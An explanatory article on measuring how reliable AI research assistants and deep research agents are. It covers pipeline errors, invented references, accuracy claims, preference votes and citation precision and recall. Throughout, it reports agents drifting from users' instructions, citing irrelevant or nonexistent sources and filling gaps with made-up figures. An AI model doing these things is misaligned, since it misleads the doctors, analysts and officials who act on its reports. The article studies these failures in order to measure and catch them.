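# Reliability of AI research assistants in high-stakes work and how to measure it

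## What is an AI research assistant, and what would make one trustworthy?

An AI research assistant is a system that finds sources, extracts information from them and writes an answer with citations. It combines a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, with a search engine or a database of publications. Researchers use these systems to review literature, and doctors, analysts and civil servants use them for questions they might once have asked a librarian. Readers can check an answer against the sources it cites, but they would save little time if they checked every citation. People who use these systems for high-stakes decisions in medicine, climate science or economics therefore need another way to know how often the answers are right.

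### Literature tools and deep research agents

Some AI research assistants search only scholarly databases. *Beyond search* (Shiri, 2026) compares several of them. Elicit screens up to 500 papers and extracts the same details from each, such as study design or population. Consensus quickly synthesizes findings, shows the common viewpoint on a "consensus meter", and ranks studies by citation counts, method and journal reputation. Both search Semantic Scholar, a database of more than 200 million publications, along with PubMed and OpenAlex.

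A deep research agent runs many searches on its own and returns a long cited report. General-purpose agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search the open web. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's choices to running a search, fetching a page, or stopping. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it decides it has enough information.

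A web agent can reach sources that no scholarly database holds, such as a ministry's statistics, but it also runs into dead links, sites that block automated visitors and pages of varying quality. Literature tools search a narrower pool of sources but don't guarantee their quality. According to Elicit's help pages, the tool summarises bad studies just as it does good ones, and it works better in some domains than others because development has concentrated on empirical research such as randomised trials. The distinction between web agents and literature tools is also blurring, since Elicit now produces research reports of its own.

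### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a doctor asks an AI research assistant whether vitamin D supplements reduce falls among people over 65 who live at home. The assistant has to interpret the question, search for sources, choose which to use, extract information from them, combine it and cite the sources.

Interpretation fails if the system drops the last condition and answers for all older people, including nursing-home residents. The system can also drop the condition later, as it collects more material. Yu and colleagues gave 100 report-writing tasks to an open-source system, Open Deep Research, and used a language model to assess the logs. In 51 runs, the system had drifted from the user's instructions.

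The system then writes search queries and gets back titles, web addresses and short extracts. A vague query such as "vitamin D elderly health" may return no trials on falls. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Yu and colleagues found ineffective queries in 47 of 100 runs with MiroThinker-30B and 41 of 100 with GPT-5-mini.

Even when the right trials are in the list, the agent may open something else. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes one such run, on a question whose answer was a mosque, the Taj-ul-Masajid. Three of the four pages with the evidence appeared in the search results, but the agent instead fetched two sections of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

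Extraction means taking the dose, the number of participants and the result from each paper. The system might report one subgroup's result as the result of the whole trial. It might also rely on the search engine's snippet without opening the paper, a behavior that Yu and colleagues found in 20 of GPT-5-mini's 100 BrowseComp runs.

Synthesis is harder, because the trials may disagree. An agent can settle on whichever it found first, or fill a gap with a figure that no source contains. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which several agents pass material along. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents contained a mistake, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in notes that combined several documents. Part of that gap may be due to the small model that wrote the notes, and the automatic marker matched human verdicts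 on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Neither point seems enough to explain such a large difference.

The citation comes last, and the system may cite a real trial for a claim about a dose that the trial never tested. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes a chemistry case in which the agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

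No single step accounts for most failures. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classified the failures in about 1,000 reports and attributed 28% to reasoning, 33% to retrieval and 39% to generation. These percentages will have changed because current products run stronger models than those 2025 systems, but an answer still has to pass through the same steps.

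Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps doesn't reliably predict how often its answers are correct. For six steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the calculation gives 0.95⁶, or about 74%, but it assumes that no step repairs another's mistake. Real agents do repair mistakes, and they also fail in ways that a log of technical faults doesn't catch. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, Yu and colleagues found that only 28% of MiroThinker's steps were free of technical faults such as choosing the wrong tool or hitting a blocked page, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 75% of its steps were free of such faults, but only 17% of its answers were correct. Fault logs help developers decide what to fix, but measuring reliability also requires grading the answers.

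### False references in official documents

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a 237-page review of the computer systems behind automated penalties in the welfare system. The consultancy Deloitte had written it for A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). One was a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague. Rudge thought it more serious that the report, which was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law, contained an invented quotation from a federal court judge.

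A corrected version, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), followed in September. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a general language-model service. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations stood. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors.

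False references helped to stop a US policy in 2026. The health department had set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and several grantees sued. Judge Christopher Cooper sided with them in part that August (Education Week, 2026). The grant documents cited seven articles. Cooper said two appeared to be entirely invented and three more were not in the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). He suspended the changes while the case continues, and called such references a hallmark of AI. That is his inference, and the health department did not respond to a request for comment.

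Cases like these can't be used to estimate an error rate, because reporters write about the documents with false references and not about those without. It is also unknown whether either text came from a tool that searches for papers. Measuring an error rate requires counting errors over a defined set of questions.

### Reliability, trust and tolerable error

Reliability is the rate at which a tool gives acceptable answers, for a stated task, population of questions and product version:

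R = P(acceptable answer | task, population of questions, version)

The result depends heavily on the conditions after the bar. In tests by Yu and colleagues, MiroThinker correctly answered 17% of the questions in BrowseComp and 73% of those in XBench-DS, another set of search problems, though only the questions had changed. When the researchers replaced MiroThinker with GPT-5-mini and kept the same two tools for searching and fetching, the XBench-DS score was 41%. Users of a commercial product may not notice a change of model, because the maker can replace it without changing the product's name or screen.

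The tester should also write a rule for what counts as "acceptable" before seeing any answers. For the vitamin D question, an answer might be acceptable if it states the effect correctly for people living at home and leaves out no large trial.

Trust is a user's willingness to act on an answer without checking it. Users can trust a tool much more than its reliability warrants, for instance when its prose is fluent, or less than it warrants after one memorable mistake. A tool is trustworthy if trusting it would be justified, which depends on what the user wants the answer for.

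A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the tool saves two hours per question and that an unnoticed wrong answer costs C hours to put right. Leaving aside the mistakes that the user would have made unaided, relying on the tool pays only while

(1 − R) × C < 2

If a mistake wastes ten hours, as it might in a reading list for a seminar, the user can tolerate errors in up to 20% of answers. If it wastes 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.2%. Harm to a patient shouldn't be measured in hours, but someone still has to decide how much error is tolerable before a test can show that the tool is good enough. A tool may therefore be trustworthy for the seminar but not for the clinic, even though its R is the same in both.

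### Counting what a tool finds and misses

The kind of error matters as well as the number. A reviewer can discard an irrelevant paper in a minute, whereas a missing trial may change the conclusion without anyone noticing. Suppose that a tool sorts 1,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant to the doctor's question:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found (tool keeps it) | 40 | 95 | 135 |
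| Missed or rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant papers that the tool keeps, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Precision is low despite the high specificity because irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones by 19 to 1, so the 10% of irrelevant papers that the tool keeps amount to 95, more than twice the 40 relevant ones.

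Overall accuracy, the share of the 1,000 decisions that are right, is 89.5%. A tool that rejected every paper would be 95% accurate but find none of the relevant papers.

All these figures depend on a reference standard, the decisions that the tester treats as correct. Experts can create one for a fixed set of papers by reading them all. On the open web, nobody knows how many relevant pages exist, so a tester can measure precision by checking what the agent returned but can only estimate sensitivity.

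### When an observation counts as evidence

Users rarely have a full table of counts. They have a maker's statement, a colleague's recommendation or a few answers that they checked themselves. An observation supports "this tool is reliable" only if it is more likely when the tool is reliable than when it is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

LR = P(observation | tool is reliable) ÷ P(observation | tool is not reliable)

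A ratio above 1 supports reliability, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The updated odds of reliability are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose a reliable tool gives acceptable answers to 95% of a hospital librarian's questions and an unreliable one to 70%. The librarian picks ten questions at random, checks the answers carefully and finds all ten acceptable. The probability of this result is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, for a reliable tool and 0.70¹⁰, about 0.028, for an unreliable one, a ratio of about 21. If the librarian initially gave the tool a 20% chance of being reliable, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds are now about 5.3 to 1, or 84%. One bad answer among the ten would have cut the ratio to 2.6 and left the chance at 39%.

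The strength of the evidence depends on the standard the tool has to meet. Suppose the purpose calls for 99% accuracy, and the worry is that the tool manages only 95%. Ten correct answers out of ten then give a likelihood ratio of just 1.5, because a tool at either level would probably get all ten right. A hundred out of a hundred would give a ratio of about 62, but even a 99% tool has only a 37% chance of answering a hundred questions without an error. These figures assume that the librarian drew the questions from the real workload, since either tool would probably answer ten easy ones correctly.

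Much of what a user sees is about as common in unreliable tools as in reliable ones, so it is weak evidence of reliability. If 99% of answers from reliable tools come in confident prose with a list of references, and so do 97% of answers from unreliable ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.02. A maker's general assurances are little better as evidence. In a help page on hallucination (the tendency of language models to make things up), Elicit says that it draws its information from papers, highlights the source and runs many internal evaluations, but it gives no error rate there. The highlighting makes answers quicker to check. The mention of internal evaluations is very weak evidence, because the maker of a poor tool could run them too. A published result can be much stronger evidence if a poor tool would have been unlikely to achieve it on the same test.

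## What does "about 90% accurate" tell a user?

For a time, Elicit suggested in the FAQ on its home page that users assume, as a rule of thumb, that around 90% of the information they saw was accurate, and said they should check the work closely. The full wording is in a May 2025 copy of the page, *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*.

### The history of the figure

Elicit did not date the entry. It was probably public by 17 October 2024, when a marketing firm repeated the figure in a help page, Keyword Strategy Tool's *How accurate is Elicit AI?*. In April 2022, when Elicit belonged to the non-profit research lab Ought, the lab's user guide, *Most important takeaways* (2022), described Elicit's output as "around 80-90% accurate, definitely not 100% accurate". The 90% figure is the top of that range and probably comes from it, though Elicit has not confirmed this.

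Neither page gives a method, though Elicit did have some measurements by then. Tay (2024), in *Recap of AI powered search tool*, notes that Elicit had released an infographic on accuracy and time saved with very little detail on how it got the results. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* mentions Elicit's claim that its accuracy was 13% to 26% higher than that of trained staff extracting data by hand, but the researchers knew of no full independent report to compare it with. Neither result explains where the 90% came from.

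Elicit seems to have since dropped the figure. By September 2025, it was describing itself on a redesigned home page as "the most accurate AI product for scientific research". A December 2025 copy of that page, *AI for scientific research*, lists four frequently asked questions, none about accuracy. Elicit's current page on limitations still includes whole passages from the 2022 guide but omits the percentage. The company now advertises separate results for search, screening and data extraction.

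Others kept repeating the number. In December 2025 a university library page, UBC Wiki's *Elicit.com*, still warned of "around 10% inaccuracies", next to a description of features Elicit had launched that year. The marketing firm turned advice on what to assume into a finding when it wrote that about 90% of Elicit's information "is accurate".

### The case for a rough figure

A rule of thumb can be useful even if nobody measured it. Someone who reads that language models sometimes make mistakes may imagine one error in a thousand statements. Someone who reads "around 90%" can expect that a page of results probably contains an error, and so has a good reason to open the sources. Ought included its estimate in a list of limitations, which it said it was sharing so that people would not rely on Elicit too much. A claim to be the most accurate product is less useful to users, because the most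 accurate tool could still be wrong a fifth of the time.

Companies rarely exaggerate the faults of their own products, so when a maker puts errors at about 10%, users can be fairly confident that errors are common. They have much less reason to believe that the rate is no higher than 10%, because the maker of a tool with 25% errors could have made the same claim. The figure is therefore a good reason not to rely on the tool unchecked where errors could do serious harm, but it doesn't prove that the tool is good enough for work where they would do little harm.

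### What the percentage leaves out

Elicit did not say what unit the 90% applies to. Suppose it fills in a table with one row for each of eight papers and five details per paper, and four of the 40 cells are wrong, each in a different row. Then 90% of the cells are right, but only half of the rows are fully correct. "The information you see" also excludes whatever the tool failed to find, even if that was the largest trial.

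Performance also depends on the type of question. On the same home page, Elicit said that it tended to work less well for theory than for empirical research, and less well for looking up facts, such as how many cars were sold in Malaysia last year. Yet it gave users a single accuracy figure for all types of question.

Elicit also did not say who decided whether a piece of information was accurate. Two later results came with that information, so readers can judge whether they agree with the choice. Elicit reported 94% accuracy in data extraction, with a language model marking the tool against 128 vetted answers. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues got between 88.8% and 92.2% for Elicit and ChatGPT, measured against data that two people had extracted.

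A single percentage also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong publication year counts as much as a report that a treatment prevented falls when it caused them. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) show that failure rates for accuracy and harmlessness can differ widely. Clinicians on their platform, MOOVE, scored answers from 13 language models from −2 to +2, separately for accuracy and for harmlessness. Any negative score counted as a clinically meaningful failure. On electrocardiogram interpretation, 86.9% of the answers failed on accuracy and 24.4% on harmlessness.

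Elicit changed while its accuracy figure stayed roughly the same. In April 2022 it took keywords from the user's question, ranked up to 1,000 papers with small language models and summarized the abstracts of the top eight. By May 2025 it extracted data from available full texts, handled up to 500 papers in a systematic review and wrote whole reports. Someone reading "around 90%" that month could not tell which of these functions the figure described, or whether anyone had checked it since the models changed.

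### How many errors to expect in one report

Take an invented example: a report contains 40 claims, and the tool that wrote it gets 90% of claims right. The reader should expect 40 × 0.10 = 4 errors. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a report with no errors at all is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

Each claim is probably right, yet the report almost certainly contains a mistake.

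Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If an assistant misreads the dose in a trial, all its later claims about that dose will be wrong. If it strays from the user's instructions, as Open Deep Research often did, the whole report may answer the wrong question. Suppose the 40 claims come from four papers, ten from each, and the tool misreads one paper in ten and gets all ten claims from it wrong. The average is still four errors per report, but the chance of a report with no errors is now 0.9⁴, about 66%. At the extreme, where errors always fall in the same report, the tool gets nine reports in ten entirely right and the tenth entirely wrong.

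| How errors occur (invented example) | Average errors per report | Chance of no errors | Fewest errors in a report that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time, independently | 4 | 1.5% | 1 |
| One paper at a time | 4 | 66% | 10 |
| One report at a time | 4 | 90% | 40 |

Clustered errors are easier to find if the user knows where to look. When the tool misreads whole papers, the user can find every misreading by checking one claim from each of the four papers. But if a report has four errors scattered at random, a user who checks four random claims will miss all of them about 64% of the time.

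Clustered errors can also do more damage. A reader may notice one odd claim that conflicts with the rest of a report, but ten wrong claims from the same misreading will agree with each other. If errors occur at the paper level, a tester who marks all 40 claims in a report has made only four independent observations, and should be less confident in the result than if all 40 were independent.

### An average that fits none of the users

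A second invented example concerns the mix of people who use a tool. Suppose that 70% of use is in biomedicine, 20% in social science and 10% in theoretical work, and that accuracy differs between them:

| Domain (invented example) | Share of use | Accuracy | Contribution to the average | Errors expected in 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 70% | 95% | 66.5 points | 2 |
| Social science | 20% | 85% | 17.0 points | 6 |
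| Theory | 10% | 65% | 6.5 points | 14 |
| All use | 100% | 90% | 90.0 points | 4 |

The maker can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though the theorist gets 65%. In a 40-claim report, theorists should expect 14 errors instead of the four implied by the advertised figure. The biomedical researcher gets better than 90% accuracy and may waste time on unnecessary checks.

The average also changes with the mix of cases, even if the tool stays the same. If the theorists stopped using it, overall accuracy would rise to 83.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 92.8%. If theory grew to 30% of use and biomedicine shrank to 50%, overall accuracy would fall to 84%. When a maker reports rising accuracy across all users, it may have improved the tool or lost the users it served worst.

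Differences between real domains can be even larger than in this example. Elhassan and colleagues found that the share of answers that failed on accuracy, harmlessness or both was 0.5% in endocrinology, 3.6% in reproductive health, 38.2% in pathology and 89.9% for electrocardiograms, which required the models to read images. The specialties did not all test the same models or ask equally hard questions, so the domain can't explain the whole spread. The systems were also chatbots answering clinical prompts, not AI research assistants that search the literature. Even so, a hospital that knew only the average failure rate would not have known that about nine in ten electrocardiogram answers failed.

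### Errors that nobody reports

A maker might try to replace a rule of thumb with feedback from real use, for instance by counting the errors that users report. In a third invented example, a tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Users notice 20 of the errors and report five. The feedback then puts the error rate at 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, when it is really 10%. In general,

reported rate = error rate × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

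which here gives 10% × 20% × 25% = 0.5%. A developer who sees only the 0.5% can't work backwards to the 10% without knowing the other two terms.

Changes in the reported error rate can also mislead. If users come to trust the tool and check half as often, they might notice 10 errors where they once noticed 20. The reported rate would halve to 0.25%, and quality would appear to have doubled on the developer's dashboard. By contrast, a simpler form for reporting errors would make an unchanged tool look worse.

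Users are also more likely to notice some errors than others. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 cases from conversations in which people compared chatbot answers. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the answer with the most mistakes. One who knew a great deal about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, while another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Complaints can therefore miss real errors and include false alarms. Twelve responses are far too few to give an error rate, and these were ordinary chatbot conversations.

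Error reports are still worth collecting. Those a developer has confirmed give a minimum count of errors, and a single report can reveal a fault that affects thousands of answers. But a low number of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

### User numbers, renewals and time saved

Makers of these tools cite popularity more often than complaints. Elicit had 200,000 monthly users in early 2024, and Tay says they found it through word of mouth. By May 2025 the company was advertising that over 2 million researchers had used it, and by December over 5 million. The later figures are running totals that include people who tried the tool once and never came back, so they can't be compared with the monthly figure.

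Even a good count of active users would be weak evidence of accuracy. People choose a research tool partly because it is free, quick or pleasant to use, and an unreliable tool can be all of these. Popularity shows that many people find a tool worth trying, and word of mouth suggests that some of them liked it. But more frequent errors would have changed their opinion only if they had noticed them.

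Renewals look more convincing, because people who renew have used the tool, but how much a renewal shows about accuracy depends on how carefully the subscriber checks the tool's claims. Suppose a subscriber reads 40 claims a week and notices 20% of errors. This person would notice about 0.8 errors a week with a tool that is 90% accurate, and about one every three months with a tool that is 99% accurate. Many such subscribers would abandon the worse tool. A subscriber who notices only 1% of errors would see about two a year from the worse tool and might well renew. A renewal by a review team that has a person extract every number independently would therefore be much stronger evidence than a renewal by a reader who only skims the summaries, but both count equally in the total number of renewals.

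Testimonials are even weaker evidence, because the maker chooses which ones to print. If a tool had 2 million users and delighted one in a thousand, its maker would have 2,000 people to quote. Elicit's home page quoted three in May 2025. The most specific testimonial came from a consultant at the German firm VDI/VDE, who wrote that some of Elicit's extractions were more comprehensive than those of manual reviewers. A marketing director wrote that Elicit "doesn't make things up like ChatGPT", but further down the same page Elicit acknowledged that language models sometimes make up inaccurate answers.

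Saving time is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of accuracy. Elicit advertised that its users "save up to 5 hours per week". According to the footnote, 10% of survey respondents reported saving five hours or more. The footnote doesn't give the typical saving or the number of respondents. A second footnote mentions pilot projects in which research groups cut data extraction time by more than half.

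Time savings of that size could make a tool well worth using, but an unreliable tool answers just as quickly as a reliable one. Users who skip the checking save the most time, and a survey of hours saved won't include a week that somebody else loses to an error the following year. Time saved indicates a tool's value only if the accuracy of the finished work is also measured.

### Search Arena and the pull of citations

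In a preference vote, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. Websites called arenas rank language models by collecting these votes. The rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out in its analysis of about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. Votes still seem closer to measuring accuracy than user numbers do, because voters have at least seen the answers.

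*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of votes on answers with web citations. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, visitors to the study's site typed in any question they liked. Two anonymous models answered side by side, with clickable citations, and the visitor could vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The team collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The 13 models were mostly web-search models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

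The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into scores, to find which features went with winning. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (A's citations − B's citations)

where β measures how strongly citations go with winning, and the difference in citations is on a normalized scale. They estimated β at 0.209. An advantage of one unit on that scale thus multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.209, or about 1.23, enough to turn an even contest into one of roughly 55 to 45. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

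The team also examined whether the cited pages supported the answers, since answers with more citations might just be better supported. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of question and downloaded the cited pages. A language model split the answers into claims and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of these judgments. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supported claims and 0.27 for the number of claims with irrelevant citations. The number of contradicted claims had no significant effect.

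Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. However, the study is correlational. Miroyan and colleagues did not add or remove citations while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been fuller or better in other ways. The two coefficients would also be closer together if the language model wrongly labelled some supporting pages as irrelevant. Even so, votes are not a good measure of citation support, because a system could have gained votes while citing pages that had nothing to do with its claims.

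The team also gave the models 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with known answers. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro got 91.8% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2%, but in the arena the Perplexity model won 66.6% of its contests and the OpenAI model won 29.3%. A user who inferred from the votes that one model got simple facts right far more often would have been mistaken. SimpleQA was too easy to separate the models and doesn't test analysis or advice, so the Perplexity model may have been better at harder tasks.

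The effect of citations also depends on which votes are counted. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reanalyzed the Search Arena data. Across all votes, longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. When both answers cited at least one news source, citation count no longer had a significant effect, but longer answers still did better.

### Votes by experts

Researchers voting on scientific answers showed the opposite preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. When an answer's lead in citation count grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. When the spread of its citations over more sources, and more evenly, grew by one standard deviation, its chance rose by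 1.8 points. ResearchQA, a much smaller set of 169 comparisons, showed the same pattern.

Expertise may explain part of the reversal, but the two arenas also worked differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature once and gave both models the same 30 passages, so extra citations there could not come from a wider search. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching, and those with a larger search setting cited more sources, so a long list of citations may sometimes have reflected better research. Together, the results suggest that votes respond to how an answer presents its sources, in ways that vary with the audience and the site's design, but not that people always like more citations.

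Expert voters can also choose an answer for reasons other than safety and accuracy, even though they can judge both when asked. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians cast 26,804 preference votes and also scored the answers. The model they preferred most often, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was second from the bottom in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these comparisons suffer from the case-mix problem.

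Comparing two answers to the same prompt, scored by the same clinician, avoids that problem. Among 5,168 such pairs, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored lower on accuracy only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored lower on harmlessness 4.0% of the time. But the preferred answer scored no higher on accuracy in 39.0% of pairs, and no higher on harmlessness in 46.0%. Many of those pairs were ties, perhaps between two good answers, and something else decided the vote. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Expert preference therefore contains some information about accuracy, but a developer who already has the accuracy scores would do better to report those.

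Some evidence suggests that the answers people like are not the ones that help them most. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI help for evaluating information. The style that improved users' accuracy most, Scaffold Explanation, ranked third in preference. The researchers warn that a developer who optimizes for satisfaction will probably end up with brief, direct and confident answers, a style associated with relying on AI too much.

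### What usage data does show

Usage data is much better evidence of what people ask. In Search Arena, only 19.3% of prompts asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or a synthesis of several sources. Prompts averaged 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA and 103 in BrowseComp, and 22.4% of conversations had more than one exchange. A SimpleQA score alone would therefore cover only a small part of what these users wanted. A language model, GPT-4.1, classified the prompts, but its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 150.

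In SciArena, only 4.8% of researchers' questions asked the system to find papers, while 32.9% asked for an explanation of a concept, 25.4% for the state of the art and 23.2% for challenges and limitations. A high score for finding papers would be useful to someone conducting a systematic review, but it would cover little of what these researchers asked.

Such proportions can supply the weights for an average like the one in the case-mix example, and developers can draw test questions from the same records. But the records are biased, because people stop asking questions that a tool answers badly, or never try them, so its weakest domains may have the fewest queries. A health question from a visitor to a public arena may also differ greatly from one a doctor would ask about a patient.

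Users who need an accuracy figure for their own work can test the tool on their own questions, as Elicit now encourages. It suggests taking a random subset of an ongoing project, or repeating part of a finished systematic review, and measuring the accuracy of data extraction, the precision and recall of screening, and the time saved. It also recommends checking who is right whenever the tool and the human reviewers disagree, because the tool was often right in Elicit's own testing. In the invented example above, a theorist who checked 100 claims from recent work would probably find about 35 errors, enough to show that the advertised 90% did not apply.

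## Does a citation show that a claim is supported?

A reader can use a citation to check a claim, but the citation alone doesn't show that the source supports it. Voters in Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, so a tester has to open the sources to see whether they support the claims.

### Six checks on one citation

Suppose an assistant writes that vitamin D supplements do not reduce falls among people over 65 who live at home, and cites a trial. A tester can check six things:

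| Check | How this citation could fail |
|---|---|
| The source exists | Nobody ever published such a trial |
| The link opens | The journal moved the article and the old address is dead |
| The page is on the topic | The page is about vitamin D and bone density |
| The page supports the claim | The trial took place in nursing homes |
| The source is sound and current | The journal has retracted the trial |
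| The claim fairly represents the wider evidence | Three larger trials found a benefit |

A program can test whether a link opens in seconds. Checking topic and support requires reading the page, and checking soundness and fairness usually requires information from outside it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the source passage and the source's reliability together. A good citation score therefore usually covers only some of the six checks.

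### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that are still in use:

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation

They held that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even if it seems obvious. When no single citation fully supports a claim but its citations together do, each citation that supports part of the claim counts towards precision.

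Here is an invented paragraph of five claims, which cites four sources, A to D:

| Claim | Cites | What the tester finds | Claim fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A followed 2,000 people for three years | A | A confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Neither trial A nor trial B found fewer falls | A, B | Each confirms its own half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Large monthly doses increased falls | C | C found no difference | No | 0 of 1 |
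| Ordinary doses are safe | None | Nothing to check | No | 0 of 0 |
| People in trial B lived at home | B, D | B confirms it; D is about bone density | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%.

Neither number measures whether a claim is true. The claim about ordinary doses lowers recall even if it is true, and a claim that repeats any error in the report of trial A still counts as supported. A tool can also improve one measure while worsening the other. If it attached every page it found to every claim, recall would rise and precision would fall sharply.

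Liu and colleagues tested four AI search systems in early 2023 and found that, on average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision) and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall). People tended to find answers from the systems with higher precision less useful (r = −0.96). The researchers suspected that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their sentences easy to support but less relevant to the question.

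### Links that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten models and agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the researchers treated the link as dead, since the page had once existed. If there was none, they classed the link as hallucinated, or invented.

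By this test, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed for either reason. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the simpler search models. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep research agents in general. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested.

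Rao and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound, but the method doesn't guarantee that. The Wayback Machine has never saved some real pages, and when one of those goes offline, the test counts its link as invented. Leaving other mistakes aside,

links counted as invented = I × (1 − a) + D × (1 − c)

where I is the number of invented links, a is the share of them for which the archive happens to hold a copy, D is the number of real links that have died, and c is the share of those that the archive saved. Suppose that 1,000 links include 30 invented ones and 50 real ones that have died, with a at 2% and c at 80%. The test then counts about 39 links as invented, 9 too many. In this example, the result is a lower bound only if the archive saved nearly all of the dead pages.

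Other errors could make the published rates too high or too low. The test misses invented addresses that happen to open a page. The program also counted failed connections as dead links, but when the researchers later opened a sample of problem links in a real browser, about half of those with connection errors led to working sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies the archive test only to pages that the server reports as missing, and describes unarchived links only as likely to be invented.

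The strongest evidence that models invent links comes from four OpenAI search models. They produced roughly 110 failed links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of the pages. If the pages had existed, the archive would probably have saved some of them, although a fault in how the program copied links out of the text could produce the same pattern.

Developers have a better test because an agent's log lists the pages it retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to discard links that a system had never retrieved. Checks on references without links are less certain. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automatic checker to screen its 2026 submissions for invented references and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

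### Dead links by field, and a partial fix

Rao and colleagues also put questions from 32 fields to three newer models. The share of links that failed was 5.4% in business, 6.2% in economics, 10.8% in healthcare and medicine, and 11.4% in theology. The failure rate could differ more between models than between fields. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures don't show how often the models invented medical sources, because they include real pages that had gone offline and the researchers took the links from the models' search records instead of the finished answers.

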